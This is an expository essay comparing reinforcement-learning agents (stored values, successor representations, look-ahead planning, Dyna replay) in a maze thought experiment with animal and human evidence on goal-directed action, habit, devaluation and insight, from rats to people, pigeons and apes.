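The agent learns its forecasts by a temporal-difference rule too. After each step, it moves the forecast for the action it took towards the state it reached plus the states it already forecasts from there. After one trip, the forecast for the left door contains only room L, and after two it also contains X. The table of forecasts takes a lot of memory (a maze with 100 places needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries), but choosing is nearly as quick as looking up a stored value. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (Kahn, Bassett and Daw, 2025) reports that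 much evidence points to people and animals using forecasts like these, although it is still unclear how they acquire them.

The forecast only tallies visits. It can include one visit to L and one visit to X without recording that L leads to X, so if room L were blocked, the agent could not tell from the tally whether it could still get to X. Such an agent can choose the left door for the sake of X without representing room L as a means to X.

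The planner does store that link. Its model contains single steps, such as that the left door leads to room L and that eating in room L means eating X. At the start it calculates

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + max Q(s′, a′)]

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and "max" selects the best action available in s′. The formula covers only one step, so the planner works out the value of the next state by applying the formula again from there, rather than looking the value up, and continues until the trip ends. The left door is worth 0 + 10, because it leads to room L, where there is no immediate reward and the best action brings X. The right door is worth 0 + 6.

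This takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. Three options at each of ten steps give 59,049 sequences. Gershman, Markman and Otto point out in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* that this growth makes exhaustive search impractical for both brains and computers.

The formula resembles the philosophers' picture of action, in which a desire and a belief about means lead to a movement. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, treats the reward term as the desire, but objects that the final value mixes up what an action leads to with how much the agent wants it. Suppose food and water are equally attractive. In one maze, one door leads to food and the other to water. In a second maze, each door leads to food half the time and water half the time. All the doors have the same value, but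 only in the first maze can the agent switch to the water door when it becomes thirsty. The planner's final value therefore leaves out as much as a stored value does, but the planner still has the parts and can redo the calculation.

### Test 1: the food goes bad

In outcome devaluation, an experimenter gives the agent some X outside the maze that makes it ill, so that X is now worth 0. The experimenter then puts the agent back at the start and records its first choice, before it can learn anything new in the maze.

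The agent with stored values still values the left door at 10 and the right door at 6, so it goes left. It would need two wasted trips to correct this. The first would lower the value of eating in room L to 0, and the second would lower the value of the left door. The successor agent changes the worth of X in its list of rewards, calculates 0 for the left door and 6 for the right, and goes right. The planner does the same.

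Devaluation therefore separates agents that track what an outcome is worth from agents that do not. The successor agent passes a devaluation test without looking ahead when it chooses. This matters because, as Russek and colleagues observe, most of the evidence for model-based behaviour in animals and people has come from such tests.

There may be an even simpler way to pass the test. Mannella, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2016), in *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation*, built a computer model of the rat brain in which the sight of a lever recalls the food that went with it. The rat's present state determines the value of the recalled food, so a rat that has just eaten its fill of pellets finds the pellet lever less attractive. The full model also uses several loops of brain areas to select goals and actions, but it does not search through sequences of actions. Its sensitivity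 to devaluation comes from recalling the food. In the maze, an agent that associated the left door with X could likewise find that door less attractive when X lost its value.

The successor agent also passes only if its later choices do not need to change. Suppose room R has a second bowl with food Z, worth 1, which the agent always ignores in favour of Y. Away from the maze, it learns that Z is now worth 20. Its forecast for the right door still includes one visit to Y and none to Z, so it values the door at 6 and goes left. The planner works out that it would choose Z in room R, so it values the right door at 20 and goes right.

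Russek and colleagues simulated a larger version of this problem, which they call policy revaluation. One agent learned a one-step model of the maze and used it to rebuild M just before choosing, but it also missed the better reward. It filled in the model with its own past habits, so it did not consider a turn it had stopped taking.

### Test 2: the foods change rooms

X is worth 10 again and Y is worth 6. The experimenter carries the agent into room L, where it finds Y, and then into room R, where it finds X. Back at the start, the agent should now go right.

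The agent with stored values has learned that eating in room L is worth 6 and eating in room R is worth 10. But it has not gone through either door since the swap, so the doors keep their old values and it goes left. The successor agent also wrongly goes left, because it has corrected its forecasts for the two rooms but its forecast for the left door still includes a visit to X. Only the planner goes right, because it combines "the left door leads to L" with "L now contains Y".

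Russek and colleagues used a blocked corridor for their version, based on the psychologist Edward Tolman's detour experiments with rats. Their successor agent learned about the barrier by being next to it, but then set off from the start straight towards it. They tried a wide range of settings for each agent, and none made a failing agent succeed. The failure comes from what the agent stores, so a faster learning rate would not help.

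*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers have traditionally taken sensitivity to either kind of change as a sign of model-based learning. The successor agent shows why the two kinds of change need to be considered separately. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* places the successor agent's behaviour between goal-directed and habitual, which seems about right.

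But in a very short maze, the swap test can give the wrong answer. Suppose an agent stores values for rooms instead of doors, and chooses by looking one step ahead to see which room each door leads to. After the swap it has 6 for room L and 10 for room R, so it takes the right-hand door and passes. Yet it would fail the devaluation test, because getting ill elsewhere doesn't change the stored value of room L. The successor agent has the reverse results, so the swap test is not just a harder version of the devaluation test. Adding a corridor between each door and its room would make this agent fail the swap test, because the corridors would keep their old values. An experimenter should therefore make the change more than one step away from the choice.

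A planner can also fail if it learns about routes too slowly. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes a simulated planner that learns about rewards faster than about routes, with learning rates of 0.9 and 0.3. In the maze, a single bad experience with X would reduce the value this planner gives X from 10 to 1, so it would pass the devaluation test. But after one visit to each room following the swap, it would still put the chance of finding X in room L at 70%. It would value the left door at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 and the right door at 7.2, and go left. After a second visit to each room, it would value the right door at 8.04 and the left at 7.96, and go right.

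After one visit, a slow planner and a successor agent would get the same results on both tests. The extra bowl of Z would distinguish them. The routes don't change in that case, so the slow planner adjusts easily, while the successor agent keeps predicting Y.

### Test 3: joining facts learned apart

An agent can solve some problems only by combining two facts it learned on separate occasions. Some pairs of facts are harder to combine than others.

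Russek and colleagues simulated an easy case, one of Tolman's experiments. The agent first wanders around a maze with no reward in it. The experimenter then repeatedly places it at one spot, where it finds a reward, without letting it walk there. When returned to the start, the successor agent takes the shortest path on its first attempt, because it already predicts which places follow which and needs only to add the reward. An agent with stored values has learned nothing about the way there. A successor representation is therefore enough to connect a route to a reward.

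In a harder case, the agent learns in a separate cage that a brass token opens a metal box containing food worth 20. Later, the experimenter puts the agent in room R of the maze, where a token is lying on the floor. The agent is then placed at the start, next to a locked box. It should go right, pick up the token, come back and open the box, a sequence it has never carried out before.

The agent with stored values goes left for X, and so does the successor agent, whose forecast for the right door does not include the token. A planner may find the solution, but only if its model treats a token as a token and a box as a box wherever they are. If the model is a table of places, it has entries for using a token in the cage and for finding one in room R, but none for opening a box at the start. Such a planner passes the swap test but fails this one, and Papineau's ape had the same limitation with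 its apples.

It matters whether the agent can see the token from the start, because the token gained value in the cage, where food followed it. If the token is visible, an agent with only stored values might fetch it because it likes tokens, and might then open the box out of habit. This is a practical worry for tests on apes and ravens, which often use objects that have earned the animal food before.

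| Agent | What it stores | X goes bad | Foods change rooms | Token in room R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | One number for each action | Left (fails) | Left (fails) | Left (fails) |
| Successor representation | A forecast for each action, and the worth of each outcome | Right (passes) | Left (fails) | Left (fails) |
| Look-ahead search | Single steps, and the worth of each outcome | Right (passes) | Right (passes) | Right, if its model applies to tokens and boxes anywhere |

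### Practising in between choices

An agent that chooses by stored values can still benefit from a model if it uses the model at other times. Around 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton designed a family of programs called Dyna that do this. As Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, describes the basic loop, the program takes an action, observes the next state and the reward, and updates both its stored values and its model of the world. In between real steps it picks a state and an action, gets the result from the model instead of the world, and updates its stored values as if this had really happened. One version uses the rule

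Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

This update is almost the same as the previous one, except that it uses the best next action instead of the one the agent actually takes. Each imagined step looks only one move ahead, but enough of them produce the same result as a deep search.

Sutton tried an early version on a six-by-nine grid maze. Without imagined steps, each trip to the goal taught the program only one more step of the route. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, it had usually found the best path by its fourth trip.

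Suppose a Dyna agent trained in the two-room maze has learned elsewhere that X is now worthless. If it simulates eating in room L, the value of doing so falls to 0, and if it then simulates going through the left door, the door's value falls to 0 too. It can now pass the devaluation test without returning to the maze. If it simulates the two steps in the opposite order, the door keeps its value of 10 until the agent simulates going through it again. The agent also has to use an updated model. If it replayed recordings of old trips, including their rewards, it would continue to value the meal at 10.

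After the swap, the rooms already have the right values, so the agent only has to imagine going through each door once. The left door's value falls to 6, the right door's rises to 10, and the agent goes right.

With enough practice, Dyna passes both tests and also handles the second bowl. Russek and colleagues found the same in their larger mazes, where a Dyna agent passed every test with enough time to replay and none without it. They also combined replay with a successor representation, so that the agent retrained its forecasts instead of its values. This agent passed every test after 10,000 replayed steps. Without enough replay, it could still adjust to a change in reward, but not to changes in the routes or in its own best choices further on.

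Practice does not guarantee that Dyna will solve the token problem. In Sutton's experiments, the model predicted that an untried action would bring no reward and leave everything as it was. A program with that model would repeatedly simulate opening the box at the start, and each time nothing would happen. Like the planner, Dyna needs a model that carries over what it learned in the cage.

Replay also cannot supply information that the agent has not gathered. When Sutton blocked a short path and opened a longer one, the programs using the rule above took about 800 steps to find the new route reliably. When he opened a shortcut and left the old path open, the only program to find the shortcut was one with a bonus for trying actions it had not tried recently.

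Sutton's programs make it harder to say when an agent is planning. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* states that "no planning intervenes between perception and action". At the door, a Dyna agent looks up a number, just as the simplest agent does. But that number came from a model of what leads to what, and will change if the model does, provided the agent has time to practise. Someone who works out a route the night before and follows it in the morning without thinking has still planned the journey. The same seems true of the Dyna agent, although its planning consists of many small steps, mostly chosen at random.

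Some tests can distinguish a Dyna agent from a planner, which searches when it chooses. One keeps the agent busy between learning about the change and being tested, so that it has no time for replay. Gershman and colleagues devised a cleverer test, in which the planner keeps its old preference and the replaying agent changes. In the maze, the agent first learns which door leads to which room. It then learns that the left door dispenses a little more food than the right, and later, when placed in the rooms, that room R, behind the right door, contains a feast. Finally, it may choose a door but knows that it will not get to enter the room. A planner chooses left, ignoring the feast because it cannot reach it. An agent with stored values and no replay also chooses left, because it has never connected the feast with the door. A Dyna agent chooses right, because replay has added the value of the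 feast to the stored value of the right door, and the agent cannot remove it at short notice.

Gershman and colleagues ran four experiments with this design, and people's choices fitted the replaying agent better than the other two agents. They acknowledge that more elaborate versions of those two could probably produce the same choices.

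## Rats and people: planning and habit in one animal

A hungry rat may press a lever because food has followed pressing in the past, giving the action a high stored value, or because the rat expects food and wants it. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson found a way to distinguish the two. They taught rats to press a lever for food, then fed them the same food away from the lever and made them ill with a mild toxin. The rats became very reluctant to eat that food. When they were returned to the lever, they were reluctant to press it as well.

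Blaisdell explains why two details of the design matter in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (2017). The rats fell ill in a different place from where they pressed, so they had no chance to connect the illness with pressing. The experimenters also gave no food in the final test, because a rat that pressed and got food it now found revolting could have learned during the test to stop.

Earlier experiments had changed the reward in the place where the animal earned it. In 1930 Tolman and Honzik ran rats through a maze of fifteen T-junctions. One group found no food at the end until the eleventh day. On the twelfth day these rats made about as few wrong turns as rats that had found food from the start. It is hard to believe that one meal did this just by rewarding the right turns at fifteen junctions, since in the simplest kind of reward learning value spreads back only one step per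 trip. In similar experiments with short mazes, it is fair to object that reward alone could explain the result.

Illness might also put a rat off pressing in general. In 1985, Colwill and Rescorla controlled for this by giving each rat a lever and a chain, one of which earned sugar solution and the other pellets. After the researchers paired one food with illness, the rats did less of the action that had earned it and carried on with the other. Balleine and Dickinson later got the same result without making the rats ill. Their rats had two levers, one for a salty solution and the other for a lemon-flavoured solution, and drank one of the solutions freely for an hour before the test. In the test, they pressed less on the lever that had earned that solution.

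To produce these results, an animal must store more than a single number for each lever, because that number does not record which food it came from. A forecast of what each lever brings would be enough, even if the animal never looks ahead when it chooses.

### Food for nothing

Devaluation changes how much the rat wants the food but not the link between pressing and food. Experimenters can test the link by also giving food when the rat hasn't pressed. Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 5% of the seconds in which it presses and never gets one otherwise. Pressing then raises its chance of a pellet by five percentage points. If the experimenter also gives it a pellet in 5% of the seconds without a press, pressing no longer affects that chance, although food follows a press as often as before. Psychologists call this *contingency degradation*. If food merely strengthened whatever the rat had just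 done, the rat should keep pressing.

Colwill and Rescorla used the lever and the chain again, but also gave the rats one of the two foods for free. The rats did less of the action that earned that food and just as much of the other, so the drop was not simply due to fullness or time spent eating. They may have grown tired of that particular food, though, in which case the experiment was partly another devaluation test.

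In a harsher version, the *omission test*, acting cancels food that would otherwise have come. The test shows that some behaviour that looks purposeful isn't. In 1979 Holland sounded a tone before food arrived, and withheld the food whenever the animal went to the food tray during the tone. The animals still learned to go to the tray.

### The belief and the desire

In 1990 Dickinson and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes turned these tests into a standard for explaining animals' actions by their beliefs and desires. An action meets the standard only if experiments show that it depends on both a belief that the action causes access to some outcome and a desire for that outcome. An animal with such a belief should adjust when experimenters change whether the action brings the outcome, once it has had a chance to learn about the change. Its behaviour should also change to match its desire when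 they change how much the outcome is worth to it.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that no experiment tests a single belief in isolation, and that the standard neglected how animals evolved and live. They also thought some failures might be reasonable. In an experiment by Hershberger, chicks could reach a food bowl only by walking away from it, but they kept walking towards it. Allen and Bekoff suggested that the chicks got the food often enough, about 30% of the time, to keep believing that approaching works.

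In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) replied with the record of a single pigeon. The bird had learned that a small visual signal meant food, and it pecked at the signal. Then the experimenters arranged for pecking to cancel the food. Because the signal no longer came before food, it lost its attraction and the pigeon stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in forty trials. If the pigeon had believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but it restarted the pecking instead.

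Pigeons may still have beliefs and desires, because the standard applies to one action at a time, and an animal may pass with a lever and fail with a food tray. The same standard applies to people. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, use beliefs and desires to explain both why a rat pulls a lever and why a scientist runs an experiment.

A rat that passes both tests comes close to using a means in Camp and Shupe's sense. It presses the lever because pressing affects whether it gets food. But it may connect the movement directly with the food, as Carruthers's bee connects a flight with nectar, without representing any state in between. The rat has little need to represent such a state when the lever delivers food at once.

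### A mouthful first

Rats fail some devaluation tests because they have not eaten the food since their hunger changed, rather than because they are acting from habit. Rats that learn to press while hungry do not immediately press less when well fed, nor do rats that learn while well fed immediately press more when hungry. Both adjust only after eating that particular food in their new state. Psychologists call this *incentive learning*. The thirsty rats that came to favour the chain only after drinking sugar solution while thirsty are another example.

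The pattern misled some early experimenters. According to Blaisdell, the first attempts at devaluation by illness failed because the rats had no chance to taste the food again after it had made them sick. Heyes and Dickinson draw a similar warning from the thirsty rats, because a researcher who did not give them the drink would wrongly conclude that they were not pressing out of desire.

Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, explain the delay by how a rat learns what food is worth. On their account, hunger does not act directly on the rat's representation of the pellet. Eating a pellet while hungry produces an emotional response, and the rat associates the pellet with that response. Until it has eaten the pellet at its new level of hunger, it relies on the old association. Habits respond directly to changes in need so,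 oddly, a rat's more automatic behaviour can reflect a change in hunger before its more deliberate behaviour does.

So even when a rat presses because of what pressing leads to, it relies on a value for the food that it learned from reward. People can also revise a food's value by reading or reasoning, as in the doughnut example, whereas these rats had to eat some of the food.

### How habits form

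Psychologists call an action *goal-directed* if it depends on its causal relation to an outcome and on that outcome's current value. A *habit* is a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. The two can look identical. Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, describe how moderately trained rats pressed a lever less after its food reward was devalued, while rats trained long past the point of learning kept pressing for food they no longer wanted.

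Dickinson proposed that long practice produces habits by changing what the animal experiences. Early in training, a rat that presses faster earns more, and a rat that slows down earns less. Once it settles into a steady rate, it no longer sees its rewards vary with its effort. If this is right, habits should form quickly when effort and reward are only loosely related from the start. On an *interval schedule*, a press earns a reward only if enough time has passed since the last one, so pressing twice as fast earns little extra. Rats do form habits on such schedules without long training, so practice alone does not explain the change.

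Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports results that this theory does not predict. Rats that press freely in long sessions can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. But when presses earned food only during a 30-second tone, rats still passed the devaluation test after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. In that experiment, the rats got food during only about half of the tones. When Bouton's group arranged for them to get food during every tone, with the same total number of rewards, the rats did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to an action once its reward becomes predictable, and that this inattention makes the action habitual.

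Other experiments have found different timing. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained groups of rats for 2, 8 or 16 days and found that pressing was sensitive to devaluation only in the middle of training. The rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* pressed for alcohol and were still sensitive to devaluation as a group after at least 100 sessions, although some individuals had become less sensitive and others more so. These rats received alcohol after a certain number of presses on average, which keeps effort and reward closely related. Dickinson's theory can therefore explain their continued sensitivity more easily than the insensitivity of Iguchi's rats early in training.

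A failed test is also weaker evidence than a passed one. *Hierarchical Action Control* warns that showing that an action is a habit is not straightforward, and incentive learning illustrates why. A rat may keep pressing out of habit, or it may not have found out yet that the food has changed.

### Habits come and go

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, used both tests on the same animals. They held each mouse's head still, which will let later experiments follow individual brain cells for days. They taught the mice to press a lever for a diluted chocolate or vanilla nutrition drink. After the early lessons, the mice trained on a schedule with waits averaging 30 seconds, some for two days and others for seven.

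In the devaluation test, each mouse drank as much as it liked of one flavour for 45 minutes and then could press the lever for ten minutes without reward. The two-day mice pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on the other one, while the seven-day mice pressed about equally often in both cases. In the hour-long omission test that followed, the drink arrived every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the clock and so delayed the drink. The two-day mice cut back, whereas the seven-day mice pressed more, earned fewer drinks, and were still pressing more the next day.

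The researchers then gave 39 mice a drug before each test and compared their behaviour. Some of the mice carried an engineered receptor, and in these the drug reduced activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that earlier studies had linked to habit. Seven-day mice with reduced activity in this region behaved like two-day mice on both tests. They pressed less for a flavour they were tired of, and they cut back when pressing delayed the drink. Since the drug acted only after training, these mice must have kept the information they needed to act on the outcome, even while they were pressing out of habit.

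Bouton's group got rats to use this information again without drugs. They gave rats with a well-established habit a single session in which sugar pellets replaced the usual grain, or the reverse, and the rats became sensitive to devaluation again. Half an hour with an irrelevant food just before the test had the same effect. These results are strong evidence against an influential model in which forming a habit erases the animal's knowledge of what the action brings.

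Changing the surroundings can also make habitual pressing goal-directed again. Steinfeld and Bouton gave rats a little lever training in one box and much more in a second box that looked, smelled and felt different. They then made the food unattractive in both. The rats pressed from habit in the second box, but their pressing was goal-directed in the first. Other rats with the same training also became goal-directed when they moved to a third box where they had never pressed a lever.

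Bouton recalls a human version of this, driving to the laboratory one day before realising that it was Sunday and the trip was supposed to be to the grocery store. Such slips are familiar, but psychologists have had trouble producing habits in people in experiments. In one study, people learned to press keys for M&Ms or Fritos over one day or three, then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough of it. Those trained for three days kept pressing for that snack. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to create habits by training, including attempts to repeat that result. Bouton suggests that habits may have formed before some feature of the procedure switched them off. This is possible, but it would be more persuasive if someone identified the feature.

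### A choice in two steps

In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues tried to measure both kinds of control in people, using a game now known as the two-step task. In each round the player first chooses between two symbols. The left one leads to a green pair of symbols 70% of the time and a blue pair 30% of the time, and the right one does the reverse. The player then picks a symbol from whichever pair appears and may win money. The chance of winning with each of these four symbols drifts slowly, so the player always has something to learn.

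The informative rounds are those in which a choice leads to the pair it doesn't usually lead to. Suppose a player chooses left, gets the blue pair, and wins. A learner with only stored values credits the win to everything it did, including choosing left, so it becomes more likely to choose left again. A planner reasons that the blue pair has turned out well and that choosing right usually leads to it, so it becomes more likely to choose right.

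Suppose the player thought the best symbol in each pair had a 0.5 chance of winning, and after the win raises the estimate for blue to 0.6. Left is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and right is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so a planner should switch to right.

| What happened last round | Stored values | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pair, win | More likely to repeat | More likely to repeat |
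| Usual pair, no win | More likely to switch | More likely to switch |
| Unusual pair, win | More likely to repeat | More likely to switch |
| Unusual pair, no win | More likely to switch | More likely to repeat |

Seventeen people played about 200 rounds each, and neither stored values alone nor planning alone explained their choices. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice overall, as stored values predict, but the effect also depended on whether that choice had led to its usual pair, as planning predicts. Activity in the striatum reflected a mixture of the two as well. These results became one of the main reasons to think that people run both processes side by side.

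Some of the mixture of planning and habit may have come from the instructions. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare explained the game through a story. In one version the player flies to one of two mountains on a magic carpet, and the wind sometimes blows the carpet to the other mountain. People who heard the story played almost entirely like planners. Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated planners with mistaken ideas of the rules, and found that the standard analysis could classify them as mixtures of planning and stored values. A player classified as a mixture may therefore be planning but misunderstand the game.

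This weakens the two-step task as evidence that each person has two processes, though it strengthens the case that people can plan. That case is still incomplete, because a player with a successor representation could switch at the right times without searching ahead. The player could store how often each first choice leads to each pair and combine this with what the pairs are now worth.

### How far ahead people look

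Players can rely much less on stored forecasts in board games, because they soon reach positions they have never seen. In the 1940s, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud and found that grandmasters chose better moves than other strong players without searching much deeper. They apparently recognised sooner which moves were worth considering.

Spoken reports leave a lot out, and chess is too complicated for researchers to reconstruct a player's search precisely. Bas van Opheusden, Wei Ji Ma and colleagues used a simpler game in a 2023 study. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game is still too large to search exhaustively, since the first four moves alone can be played in about 1.4 million ways (36 × 35 × 34 × 33).

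The researchers fitted a program to each player's moves. It scores positions by features such as three pieces in a row with a gap, extends the most promising line by another move, and discards lines that score poorly. It sometimes misses a feature, as people do. To estimate how far ahead a player looks, the researchers measured the length of the line the program rated highest. By this measure, people looked further ahead as they became more skilled, in the laboratory and in a very large set of games played on phones.

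These depths are inferred from people's moves, and a different program might yield different ones. But the fitted program also predicted how long people took to move and where they looked, which would be surprising if they were only recalling stored values. People search a few promising lines and, where the search stops, they do use stored values, in the form of a quick sense of how good the position is.

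### Goals that outlast their reasons

People often stick with an end after a better one comes along, which an ideal planner would not do. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that this is frequently sensible. In one experiment they review, adults and children chose between two goals and learned what each would cost either before or after choosing. Those who learned the costs after choosing tended to keep their choice, although they had not yet spent anything on it.

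In another experiment, people worked towards a goal while its value and the values of the alternatives kept changing. The further they got, the less notice they took of improvements in the alternatives, but they still responded when their goal lost value. In the two-room maze, such a person would stop going left once food X went bad, but might never notice that room R now had something better.

Holton and colleagues think persistence saves the effort of constantly comparing all the options and, much as Bratman argues, protects a decision from passing temptations. They also think that adopting a goal can make progress towards it rewarding. Their example, from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, is of people who take up a sport for the exercise or the company but are driven by the urge to win once the game has started. Winning first served other ends, but for an hour or so it becomes an end itself.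 This resembles the animal that comes to want to pass a landmark on its way to food, except that past reward taught the animal to like the landmark, while the players seem to acquire their desire by deciding to play.

If this account is right, people still plan, but planning controls less of their behaviour than we might assume. Holton and colleagues cite a sequential task in which people tended to choose their goals by stored values and then planned how to reach them. Similarly, someone might decide on lasagne because it has usually turned out well, find that the shop has no pasta sheets, and drive across town for some without considering a curry. They search flexibly for the means after choosing the end almost out of habit. A laboratory task can't establish that people choose every goal this way, but it shows that finding good means does not require working out which end to have.

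### Plans people pick up from each other

A more radical doubt is whether people work out plans that last for weeks or years at all. Such plans seem hard to learn from reward, because it comes long after the actions that earned it. People may instead pick up routines from those around them, such as saving for a deposit or revising before an exam, and follow them because others approve or because they want to be the sort of person who does these things. Communities would tend to keep the routines that worked. People would then look like planners for much the same reason that ants do, except that their routines would come from cultural rather than natural selection.

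People surely get some of their plans from others. Few would think of a pension unprompted, and even the mathematician may read up on neighbouring fields because a supervisor taught her to do so when stuck. But where a plan came from does not settle whether someone now uses it as a means to an end. If she would stop reading on learning that those fields' tools could not help with her proof, her reading is a means, whoever gave her the idea. The magic-carpet result suggests how learning from others and planning fit together. People learned from someone else's story how the game worked, then used that knowledge to make choices the story had not told them to make. Being told what an action leads to is also a way round the problem of late rewards.

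The two-step task and the board game last only minutes, however, so they are weak evidence about long-term behaviour such as saving for a pension. A proper test would examine what people do when a long-term routine loses its point. Suppose a student is taking a course because a certain employer requires it, and the employer drops the requirement. If the student carried on, we still couldn't be sure it was only routine, because Holton's stubborn planners might also carry on. We would learn more if the course closed while the employer still required it. A stubborn planner would look for another way to qualify, while someone who was only following a routine would not know what to do next.

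If most people turned out to be in the second position, humans would no longer be the clear case of long-range planning, though they would still be a clear case of planning over the length of a game or a shopping trip. It seems unlikely that everyone is in the second position, but most people could easily be in it in some parts of their lives.

Animals that plan would therefore be hard to separate from animals that merely learn, even with complete evidence about every species. Steinfeld and Bouton's rat presses a lever in one box because it wants the food, and presses the same lever in another box from habit. A person may choose dinner by stored value and plan the shopping. In both cases, the distinction seems to be between processes within one animal. Species may also differ in whether they have any capacity to work back from outcomes to actions, but the lever experiments show that rats,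 like people, have some. The experiments leave open whether any animal besides us can string several such steps together, using an intermediate means that it does not already like.

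## Apes and ravens: foresight or rewarded objects

In 1917 the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler reported an experiment in which a chimpanzee seemed to use a means that it did not already like. According to *'Insight' in the pigeon* (Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues, 1984), Köhler placed a banana in the corner of a room, too high for the animals to reach, and left a little crate on the floor roughly two and a half metres from the point below it. Six chimpanzees jumped for the banana and missed. One of them paced for several minutes, then suddenly moved the crate to within half a metre of the banana, sprang up and tore it down.

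Köhler credited the chimpanzee with *insight*, a sudden grasp of how the parts of the problem fitted together. A chimpanzee has no obvious reason to want a crate in the corner except to reach the banana, so the crate's new position looks like a means in Camp and Shupe's sense. But Cook and Fowler (2013) point out in *"Insight" in pigeons* that psychologists know little about what these chimpanzees had done with boxes before.

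### Pigeons that moved a box

Pigeons do not normally push objects towards targets or climb on them to reach things, so Epstein and colleagues could control what their birds knew about both. They taught the two skills in separate lessons. In some, a bird got grain for pushing a cardboard box towards a green spot, but none for pushing it when there was no spot. In others, it got grain for climbing onto a fixed box and pecking a toy banana above it. The researchers also left each bird alone with the banana out of reach until the bird gave up jumping and flying at it.

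For the test, the researchers hung the banana out of reach, put the box somewhere else and left out the spot. They had never rewarded a bird for pushing the box towards the banana. The first three birds looked back and forth between the banana and the box, then suddenly started pushing the box towards the banana, correcting its course as they went. They stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked the banana in under two minutes.

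Birds with gaps in their training did much worse. Two that had learned to climb and peck but not to push left the box where it was. Two others that had learned to push, but not towards anything, pushed the box all over the chamber. One of these stopped in the right place after more than 14 minutes.

In Epstein and colleagues' explanation of the successes, the sight of the box prompted the birds to push, and once the box was under the banana, they saw the scene in which they had learned to climb. This explanation doesn't assume that the birds knew what the pushing was for. The researchers could not fully explain why the birds pushed *towards* the banana, but birds did so only if they had learned to peck it. Epstein (1985), in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Three Repertoires*, went further and taught a pigeon to climb, push and peck as three separate skills.

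Cook and Fowler repeated the original result with two pigeons, which took 128 and 166 seconds. They then gave pigeons two boxes, only one of which a pigeon could stand on. A bird that pushed a box in order to stand on it should have chosen that one, but the pigeons pushed both. This is a much better test than the single box, because pushing either box had earned the same rewards in training, so stored value could not have led the birds to the right one. The result suggests that pigeons can produce a sudden, new and suitable solution without treating the box as a means. Köhler's chimpanzee may still have understood more, since nobody tested it with a crate that it couldn't stand on.

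### Insight in animals and people

Eli Shupe thinks the word "insight" has misled researchers. Psychologists who study people use it for a solution that comes suddenly, usually after the person has been stuck, with a change in how they see the problem and a feeling of "aha!". In a standard example, people try to join nine dots arranged in a square with four straight lines, without lifting the pencil, and tend to get stuck until they realise that the lines can go outside the square. Researchers who study animals cannot ask their subjects about the feeling, so they mostly use the zoologist William Thorpe's definition, which requires a new and useful response that appears suddenly, without trial and error.

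Shupe (2024), in *The irreconcilability of insight*, gives an example that meets Thorpe's definition but involves no insight in the human sense. A tall person with a back injury can no longer reach the pancake mix on the top shelf. They consider what they could stand on, fetch a chair, climb up and knock the box down with their cane. They made a plan without ever being stuck or surprised by the answer.

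Shupe suspects that most "insightful" animals are more like this person than like someone solving the nine dots, and proposes treating the experiments as research on means-end reasoning. Another reason to do so is that animal researchers use "insight" to mean that an animal did more than associate, while some psychologists think human insight comes from association. The proposal gives the experiments a clearer question, but researchers still have to show that an animal acted because of what the object would let it do. Epstein's pigeons show that a solution can easily give that impression.

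### Saving a tool for later

Köhler's chimpanzees could always see the food. Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, write that he proposed a harder test. The reward would be in one room and the means of getting it in another, and the animal could enter the two rooms only at different times.

Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, taught five bonobos and five orangutans to get fruit out of an apparatus with a tool. They then blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose from suitable and unsuitable tools, and sent it to a waiting room. After it left, they removed any tools it had left behind. An hour later the ape could return and use the apparatus if it had brought a suitable tool.

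The apes returned with a suitable tool and got the food about 30% of the time, according to Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead*. That rate is better than it may sound, because an ape could fail by choosing an unsuitable tool, taking nothing or leaving the tool in the waiting room. Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead* reports that the apes did significantly better than chance, and that an orangutan called Dokana succeeded 15 times out of 16. After a 14-hour wait, Dokana brought the right tool on 7 of 11 trials and a bonobo called Kuno succeeded on 8 of 12. Apes also succeeded when they could not see the apparatus while choosing.

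Mulcahy and Call added a test to check whether the apes had merely linked the tool with food. Apes that had not taken part in the earlier tests got a reward for bringing back the right tool, but had no apparatus to use it on. They brought it back on only 2 of 16 trials. If a reward alone were enough to make apes carry the tool, these apes should have done better.

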